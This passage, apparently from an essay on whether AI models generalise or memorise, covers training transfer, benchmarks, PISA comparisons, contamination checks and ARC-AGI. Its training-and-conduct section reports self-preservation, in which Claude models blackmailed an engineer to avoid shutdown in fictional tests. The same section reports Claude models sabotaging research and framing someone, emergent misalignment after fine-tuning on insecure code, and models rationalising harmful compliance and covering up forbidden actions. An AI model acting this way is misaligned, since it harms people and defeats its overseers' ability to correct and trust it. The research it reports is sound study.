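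| Following instructions | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 61.3% | 52.8% |

The solutions in the last column were often short and left out steps, and training on them made the model worse at everything in the table. In the number game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, which takes trial and error but no knowledge of science. After training on it, the model answered 53% of the science questions correctly, up from 44%. Ren and colleagues think the model learned to try something, check it and go back if it fails, and that this carried over to the science questions. Thorndike and Woodworth would not have expected training on a number game to transfer this far, unless checking one's work counts as an identical element.

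Not every model benefited. InternLM2.5-20B, which started out weaker, hardly improved in mathematics after training on the game. The smallest model in another comparison, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing even from the mathematics examples. It copied their great length but did not reason better.

Repetition helped too. In one experiment the researchers held the number of training steps fixed and compared eight passes through 2,500 examples with a single pass through 20,000. The model trained on the repeated examples scored 59.9% in science, and the other scored 46.8%. A model trained on eight passes through all 20,000, with larger batches, scored 63.3%. So a model can need repetition to learn something general, as in Wu, Das and colleagues' experiments on rote learning, but it also benefits from variety.

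#### The same amount of practice

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, identified another problem with the earlier comparisons. In reinforcement learning, a model typically attempts each problem several times, eight in this case, while supervised fine-tuning often uses one solution per problem, so the two methods give different amounts of practice on the same problems.

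The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 33.8 on twelve tests outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised this to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning with one correct solution per problem did less well. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers supplied as many correct solutions as the model had found in reinforcement learning, about 39,000. When they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers to match the total, the two methods performed about equally well. Wrong attempts may help because many of their steps are still correct. A mixture of 90% solutions from the model that had gone through reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model gave the best results, better than reinforcement learning itself.

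Hou and colleagues suggest that training on more solutions helps because they include rare methods. They had another AI model label the methods in the training solutions and counted 138, most of them uncommon. Larger sets covered more of these methods, and the trained models then used them to solve more problems in other subjects. As in Lin and colleagues' work, the best training material depended on earlier reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn broadly by imitation, but not that imitation could replace the search for solutions.

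Such training may create an ability or bring out one the model already had. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a study in which as few as ten examples with corrupted content improved reasoning substantially. Ten faulty examples can't teach much mathematics, so they probably taught the model to set out its reasoning in a more useful form. If much of the transfer from mathematics to science happens this way, it relies on science the model learned in earlier training.

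### Training and conduct

Training can also change a model's behaviour outside the subject it was trained on. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on mathematics with long reasoning became more likely to comply with harmful requests. They often justified complying, for example by concluding that the purpose was educational. Such justifications appeared in 6% of responses before training, 31% after training on the solutions alone and 67% after training with the long reasoning. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to keep looking for ways round obstacles, and did the same with their own tendency to refuse.

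A better-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and does not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

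In a control experiment, the code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become hostile, so the insecure code alone did not cause the hostility. A likely explanation is that the first set of examples portrays an assistant that deceives people, and the model learned to behave like one in general.

#### Good behaviour with and without reasons

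Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to make good behaviour spread in the same way. They work on Claude, the family of models made by the company Anthropic. In tests with fictional dilemmas, some earlier Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers tried several kinds of training on one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it misbehaved across the three scenarios. They give the amount of training material in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

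| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The training in the second row is the closest equivalent of drill. The model saw about 10,000 examples of an assistant doing the right thing in situations much like the test, and improved only a little. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its values worked much better.

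The advice in the last row was less like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to help them think it through. Training on it had the same effect with one twenty-eighth of the material, and the resulting model also did best in an automated audit covering many other kinds of misconduct. Training on test-like dilemmas had improved the test result without reducing misconduct in such audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because a developer could lose the ability to detect a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

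The reasons given in the advice may not explain all of the difference. To produce the advice, Claude drafted a response and then rewrote it to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, even though the drafts were also advice about dilemmas. The quality of the responses clearly mattered a great deal, but better responses probably contain better reasons, so it is hard to separate the effect of quality from the effect of reasons.

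The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In a separate set of experiments, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large enough collection. The models that recalled the constitution best also tended to answer open questions in keeping with it and to blackmail less, though the team had worried that a model might only learn to recite it. Memorising the constitution and adopting its values did not go together completely, since the models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think.

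These experiments come from one company and its own models, and no set of tests can cover every situation. Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of Claude at the same company, gave a more sober view. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), he wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. His view is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it covers a much wider range of situations than three fictional dilemmas. Better training material can evidently extend good conduct to more situations, but not to all of them.

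### New proofs and paid work

The experiments so far all use tests that people had already solved, but in the autumn of 2026 AI models solved open problems. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, finding approximate solutions even slightly better than those from standard methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and a computer has checked every step.

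No model could have memorised these proofs, because they did not exist. Mathematics is also where developers can most easily use reinforcement learning, since a program can check an answer or a proof. The companies haven't said how much each part of the training contributed, but training on checkable problems can evidently help produce new results as well as higher test scores. Sutskever's first student would not be expected to produce new results. People also played a part. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

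By Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, however, the transfer was far in some ways and near in others. The problems were much harder than anything in a training set and needed new ideas, but they were still mathematics, and a computer could still check the result. We can learn little from the proofs about how the same training affects work that has no correct answer.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to that. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, can complete real freelance projects. Clients had already paid a professional for each project, and an agent succeeds if people judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time completed 2.5% of the projects. Sutskever spoke a month later, when it was reasonable to see a large gap between test scores and useful work. In November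 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is good evidence that AI models are improving at more than contest problems. It is weaker evidence that skills transfer from those problems, because developers may also have trained their models on projects like those in the index. Outsiders can't tell how much each kind of training contributed to the gain. The best agent still fell short on almost three projects in five.

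In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect both the technology and its effects on society to be transformative. The way models are trained gives some reason to expect such a gap. A program can check a million proofs overnight, whereas a client may need an hour to decide whether one design is any good, so developers can reward far more attempts at checkable tasks than at open-ended ones.

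The index shows that models are also improving quickly at open-ended work, but the gap between that and their performance on test-like problems could still be growing. This is difficult to measure because there is no common scale for comparing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a well-designed brochure.

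## How could a test tell understanding from reproduced patterns?

A test can rule out particular shortcuts, such as recalling a stored answer or applying a familiar procedure without checking that it fits, but the answers alone cannot prove that a student or an AI model understands something. Researchers have several ways to rule out shortcuts when testing AI models, though each leaves others possible.

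### A machine with every answer stored

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that converses sensibly without any intelligence. Its programmers write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one party sounds like an ordinary person. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. The replies are sensible because the programmers chose them, but the machine only looks them up.

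Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it, so two systems could respond identically to everything anyone might ask even if only one were intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its use of language shows this, whatever its internal processes. If that is right, a good enough tester could expose this lack, perhaps by asking about something that happened after the programmers finished.

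Nobody could build the machine anyway. Suppose that a tester can choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns. The number of conversations to prepare for is

1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰

while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A language model with 7 billion adjustable values can store perhaps 3 gigabytes, on the estimate given earlier. If a model keeps giving correct answers to questions that nobody had written down before, it can't be reading them all from a table.

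A fixed test, however, needs only a tiny table, with forty stored answers for forty published questions. Block's objection therefore applies fully to any test whose questions have leaked, and partly to a test with new questions of only a few types, because a model can store one procedure for each type. Anyone who infers understanding from answers makes assumptions about how the test-taker produced them. Teachers usually have good reason to make such assumptions about their pupils, but the same assumptions may be wrong for a model.

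### Tests made for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, spell out one of these assumptions. If a pupil can explain that a haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, a teacher will usually conclude that the pupil knows what a haiku is. People misunderstand the idea in only a few predictable ways, though countless others are possible in theory. A pupil who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

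The argument can be put formally. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function f that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let f* be the correct one. Let H be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A set of questions S is what Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone if the following is true of every f in H:

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

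In other words, no person who misunderstands the concept can get all the questions in S right. Let M be the set of interpretations that language models might hold. If M is the same as H, the test works for models too. But M may contain an interpretation that is correct for every question in S and wrong elsewhere, in a way that no human interpretation is. A model with that interpretation passes the test without understanding the concept. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

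To look for such cases, the researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then checked whether a model that had given a correct definition could also use the concept:

| Task | Failure rate after a correct definition |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether something is an example | 0.55 |
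| Producing an example | 0.40 |
| Editing something to make it an example, or to stop it being one | 0.40 |

The first figure is on a scale where guessing scores 1, so it means the models were wrong about 27% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give people the same tasks for comparison. They also assume that people who can define a concept can use it, which is doubtful. The debate about rote learning started because pupils can recite πr² without knowing what to do with it, and Chan's students in Malaysia wanted to copy out values of k that they didn't understand. So a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in people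 too. The researchers partly dealt with this by also requiring several correct classifications before they credited a model with the concept. The models' later answers were only modestly better under this stricter requirement, so for those models the finding doesn't depend on definitions alone.

Even if M and H differ, a model's good exam result still predicts success on further questions of the same kind. But it may not predict success on the other tasks that we would trust a person with the same result to do.

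### AI models on PISA questions

PISA depends on the assumption about shared misunderstandings in two ways. Its authors write questions to expose the mistakes that 15-year-olds make, and they place each question on the scale according to how many students get it right. The OECD gave some of the questions to two early OpenAI models. The reading and science results come from the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* and the mathematics results from the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*:

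| | Reading | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 73% | 66% | 35% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 85% | 84% | 40% |
| Average student | Below both models | Below both models | 51% |

GPT-4 therefore scored well above the average student in science and well below in mathematics. Few students do this, since scores in the two subjects correlate at 0.88 within OECD countries. We could safely predict that a student who scored 84% in science would do well in mathematics, but the same prediction would have been wrong for GPT-4.

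Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *PISA-Bench*, used 122 PISA questions that include pictures. GPT-4o answered 71% correctly in English and between 65% and 70% in five other languages. For the questions with published difficulties, the researchers also estimated scores on the PISA scale using the Rasch model, a standard formula in test design:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and d is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%, and when θ is one unit higher, it is 73%. The researchers found the θ that best fitted each model's right and wrong answers and converted it to PISA points, with limits at 200 and 800.

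In English, GPT-4o came out at 576 in mathematics, which is more than 80 points above the United States average in any round but below Shanghai's 600 and 613. In reading it got every question right and so received the maximum of 800. The paper's text describes the models as worse than students in mathematics, but its own table contradicts this for the stronger ones. (The table also lists scores for China in 2022, when no mainland students were tested. They are Macao's.)

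These estimates are very rough. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 632 in mathematics, 56 points more than GPT-4o, although it answered fewer of the 122 questions correctly. A tiny model with 256 million parameters scored 387 in English and 526 in Spanish. Haller and colleagues warn that the figures are not evidence that models match or exceed students. More questions would make the estimates steadier, but the formula would still depend on the assumption that what is hard for students is hard for models. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes with numbers and graphs than a small model, but it was not clearly better at spatial problems, such as counting dice seen from above.

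All of these models are now old, and school exams have become too easy to separate today's best models. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored at least 94% in every subject area of Brazil's 2024 university entrance exam, and 100% in languages. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, so a very high PISA score from one of them would not be surprising. Finding out how a model gets such scores requires a different kind of test.

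### New questions to match the old

The most direct way to rule out stored answers is to write a new test that resembles the old one in everything but its questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, the set of school word problems mentioned earlier. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. In one of them, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the model has to find the price at which he should sell. (It is $44.)

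A lower score on the new test is evidence of memorisation only if the new test is no harder, so the team went to great lengths to match the two:

1. Writers saw three GSM8K problems and produced new ones with a given number of steps, without help from AI.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team threw out any on which they disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived this stage.
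3. The team discarded more problems until the sizes of the answers matched, because models do worse with large numbers.
4. People tried to pick out the one new problem from a set of five. They succeeded 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% they would get by guessing.
5. People solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new ones were, if anything, slightly easier.

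Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did consistently worse. The leading models at the time did about equally well on both tests. Even the models that did worse could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of them.

The leading models' results could mean that their developers were more careful to keep GSM8K out of the training data, or that the models saw it but still learned to solve such problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have protected just that model from contamination.

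Matched questions rule out the possibility that a model has memorised the answers, but it may still have memorised the procedure. A model trained on thousands of problems about buying and selling will do well on both tests, like the pupil who works out the floor area of a revolving door after a worksheet on circles. Writing matched questions also takes a lot of work, and the method works only while they stay secret.

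### Altered questions

An easier approach is to change existing questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by a team at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers can be changed automatically. A model that repeats a stored answer will be wrong once the numbers change. Many models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set of numbers to another, though GPT-4o's average hardly changed. But harder arithmetic may explain some of the drop, and a model that has memorised the procedure can still pass, because the procedure stays the same.

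Another part of the study added details to problems that seemed relevant but weren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwi fruit on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%. A remembered procedure that uses every number is a handicap here, since numbers in word problems nearly always matter. It would also be a handicap for many schoolchildren, but the study did not test any.

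*MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes the two kinds of change separately to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) explains in a review of such tests that the original method of solution still works after the simple change but not after the hard one. In the fencing problems, changing 24 metres of fence to 30 is a simple change, and replacing one side of the fence with a wall is a hard one. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong model at the time, scored about 16 percentage points lower on the hard versions than on the simple ones.

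Hard changes come closest to testing whether a model knows when its method applies. But according to the paper, they also require harder problem-solving, so a model that understands both versions could still do worse on the second. One way to separate difficulty from a lack of understanding is to give both versions to people who have seen neither, and subtract their drop in score from the model's. Another is to examine the model's wrong answers. For the pen beside the wall, the old procedure gives 32 square metres instead of 64. A model that answers 32 has very likely applied that procedure, whereas an answer of 60 may only be a slip.

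The models in both studies date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores don't show how the models of late 2026 would perform. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, is clearly not limited to copying solutions to school problems. Testers can still use the technique on such models, but they need to start with problems hard enough that scores could drop.

### Checks for contamination

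Testers can also search the training data for the test questions. Developers commonly remove passages that share long strings of words with a test. This catches copies but not translations or paraphrases. One GSM8K problem begins, "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week", and a German version would share almost nothing with the English except the name and the numbers. Some developers therefore also compare texts by meaning, but then they have to choose a cutoff for similarity, and a very strict one would also remove ordinary teaching material.

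Outsiders rarely have access to a model's training data, so they have to look for signs of memorisation in its behaviour. One sign is a high probability assigned to the exact wording of a test question. Zhang, Da and colleagues found that models which assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops in score on the new problems, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that they had memorised part of the test. A model can also assign text a high probability because it is written in a common style, so the check is better for comparing models than for showing that a particular model memorised the test.

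A third method is to remove information that the model needs. When Haller and colleagues took the pictures out of their PISA questions, one model's average accuracy fell from 60% to 35%, and another's from 57% to 35%. This shows that the two models usually needed the picture, but it is not enough to establish the researchers' conclusion that the models had not trained on the questions. The researchers had reworded the questions and written new answer options for some of them, so a model might have seen the originals without recognising them from the text alone. They also ran the check only on two small models, not on GPT-4o, which had the best results.

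Even a perfect contamination check would show only that a model had not seen the questions, not how much it had practised on similar ones. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, such practice alone raised scores substantially.

### Tasks that the model must learn during the test

A tester can set tasks that a model can only learn on the spot, instead of trying to find out what it has already learned. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are of little use.

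Language models did poorly on these puzzles for years, then improved suddenly. GPT-4o solved about 5% of the first version in 2024, and by that December an early version of o3, which had trained on many of the public examples, had reached 76%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, contrasts language models' scores of over 90% on many MMLU subjects with less than 20% on ARC-AGI-2, and infers that broad knowledge and flexible reasoning are separate challenges. The ARC-AGI-2 figure was already out of date when the survey appeared, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 77% in February 2026.

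Part of such a rise may come from practice on the same type of puzzle, even when the test puzzles themselves are new. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), experience with the earlier versions suggests that models can overfit even a carefully designed set of puzzles once developers aim their training data at it.

The third version therefore uses small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, much as students had to work out how to use an unfamiliar vending machine in PISA 2012. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the score depends partly on how many actions the player needs, so researchers can compare how efficiently people and AI models learn. In March 2026, the paper that introduced the games described them as the only test of general agents that models had not yet mastered. That description is weak evidence about the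 models of December, because scores on the first two versions rose so fast.

A high score on such games doesn't necessarily require much understanding either. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, wrote a program that learns nothing in advance. It keeps a map of the screens it has seen and the actions it has not yet tried on each, and explores them systematically. In a preview of the games it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than the best language models of the time. A person who solved 30 levels would almost certainly have grasped how the games work, but the program succeeded mostly through systematic search. Mancoridis and colleagues' problem therefore also arises in a test designed for machines. Counting actions helps distinguish understanding from search, because trying everything takes many more moves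 than knowing what to do.

### An invented example of relative performance

PISA's relative performance is another way of using unfamiliar tasks, and it is easy to carry over to AI models. Take five models, all of them invented, with scores on a well-known benchmark and on a set of unfamiliar tasks:

| Invented model | Benchmark | Unfamiliar tasks | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 31 | 30 | +1 |
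| B | 60 | 37 | 38 | −1 |
| C | 70 | 45 | 46 | −1 |
| D | 80 | 55 | 54 | +1 |
| E | 90 | 50 | 62 | −12 |

The predictions come from the straight line that best fits models A to D:

predicted score = 0.8 × benchmark score − 10

For model E this gives 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62, and its actual score is 12 points lower. E has the best benchmark score of the five but does worse than D on the unfamiliar tasks. E may have memorised the benchmark, but these scores are not enough to be sure.

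Perhaps E would have scored 75 on questions it had never seen, and owes the other 15 points to leaked answers. A score of 75 predicts exactly 50 on the unfamiliar tasks, so the leak would explain the whole shortfall. But E's developers may instead have trained it so well in the benchmark's subject that it can now solve 90% of such problems, including new ones, while its ability on unfamiliar tasks has stayed the same. The shortfall would then appear because E had improved in the benchmark's subject. Or E may be able to solve 62% of the unfamiliar tasks but lose marks because it runs out of time or gives its answers in the wrong format.

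All three histories produce the same −12. To tell them apart, we need two more tests:

| Invented history of model E | New questions like the benchmark's | Unfamiliar tasks with more time and a familiar format |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 75 | 50 |
| Excellent training in the subject | 90 | 50 |
| Trouble with time or format | 90 | 62 |

Shanghai's 51-point shortfall in 2012 is ambiguous in the same way, because good teaching and the switch from paper to screen could both have contributed.

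E's benchmark score also lies beyond those of the models used to fit the line, and the true relationship may flatten out there. With only four models, a single odd result would change the line noticeably. A model with a difference of zero may still have memorised part of the benchmark. If A, B, C and D had all memorised part of it, their inflated scores would have shaped the line, and another model that had memorised just as much would fall on it.

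### Are students and models comparable?

The comparison between students and models is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Teachers can't observe understanding directly in a pupil's head, and testers can't read it from a model's billions of parameters, so both have to infer it from answers. The same precautions work for both, such as new questions, changed conditions and tasks that must be learned on the spot. If we accept a student's success on a well-designed new problem as evidence of understanding, it would be arbitrary to dismiss a model's success without a specific reason, such as a known shortcut.

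*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises most claims about "human-level" AI because they often rely on small groups of people who happened to be available. But it also cites research in which the mistakes of people and models correlate, provided the researchers have a good measure of difficulty. In tasks such as addition and anagrams, both fail on harder versions.

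They propose to measure difficulty by the share of the world's population, p, that could answer a question:

level = −log p, to a base B

With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The revolving-door question, which 3% of PISA students solved, would be at about level 1.5 if everyone in the world did as well as those students. The researchers chose a separate base for each ability. They estimated the share of people who could answer each question from the results of PISA and other tests, and used a language model to make estimates for people who had not taken those tests, so the scale is less certain than its formula suggests. Compared with people, current models were further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities.

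So a common scale is possible in principle. Whether Chinese students' results are a useful guide to AI models depends on how similar the students and the models are in several more specific ways.

#### The amount of data

Qwen3, one of the model families that Haller and colleagues tested, learned from 36 trillion tokens. Researchers often use 100 million words as a rough figure for what a child has heard by early adolescence, so the model had roughly 300,000 times as many words. Children also see and touch things and talk to people, which a word count leaves out.

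This difference matters a great deal when judging how efficiently models learn. It matters less when judging whether they understand, because an ability that works on new problems is just as real if it took a trillion examples to acquire. The difference mainly complicates testing, because the more a model has read, the harder it is to find a problem unlike anything in its training data.

#### Exposure to the questions

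The OECD keeps most PISA questions secret so that it can reuse them, which means students have almost certainly never seen the questions they are given. Researchers testing a model usually have only the published questions, which have been on the internet for years along with their answers. Haller and colleagues used questions from 2012 and earlier. The same test is therefore stronger evidence of transfer for a student than for a model, unless someone has ruled out that the questions were in the model's training data. This weakens the argument from China, which depends on the two cases being alike in this respect.

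#### Effort and elicitation

The experiment with paid American students showed that a test score can understate what a student knows. The OECD also reports that the share of "hasty readers", who rush through a text and give quick wrong answers, almost doubled between 2018 and 2025.

A model's score depends on elicitation, the way testers get it to show what it can do. This includes the wording of the instructions, the tools and the room for reasoning. Zhang, Da and colleagues raised the usual output limit from 256 tokens to 1,000 because some models were running out of space before they reached an answer. With the lower limit, those models would have looked worse at arithmetic than they were. Poor elicitation distorts a model's score in a similar way to how boredom distorts a student's, but it is much easier to investigate. Testers can give the same model the same question under twenty different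 conditions, while a student's later attempts would be affected by having already seen the question.

#### What counts as new

How new a problem is depends on what the learner has seen before, and this is where students and AI models differ most. For students in Shanghai, researchers could compare PISA with textbooks, exam papers and lessons, which would take a lot of work but be manageable, and would give a fair idea of what was unfamiliar. For a model trained on trillions of words, outsiders can't list every similar problem it has seen, and even its developers would find this very difficult. But developers can vary what a model sees by training copies with and without a certain kind of problem.

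Neither a PISA average nor a model's test score shows how understanding is distributed. B-S-J-Z's 612 in mathematics in 2025 is an average over thousands of students, some of whom may understand nearly everything while others get by on memorised formulas. A model's score comes from a single learner, but that learner may have memorised one topic and understood another.

The OECD could make a fairer comparison by running models on its secret questions, on its own computers, and then giving both students and models a second set, changed so that the original methods no longer work. If the models' scores fell further than those of students who had started at the same level, that would be evidence that the models relied more on familiar procedures. If both fell by the same amount, there would be less reason to trust the students' original scores more than the models'.
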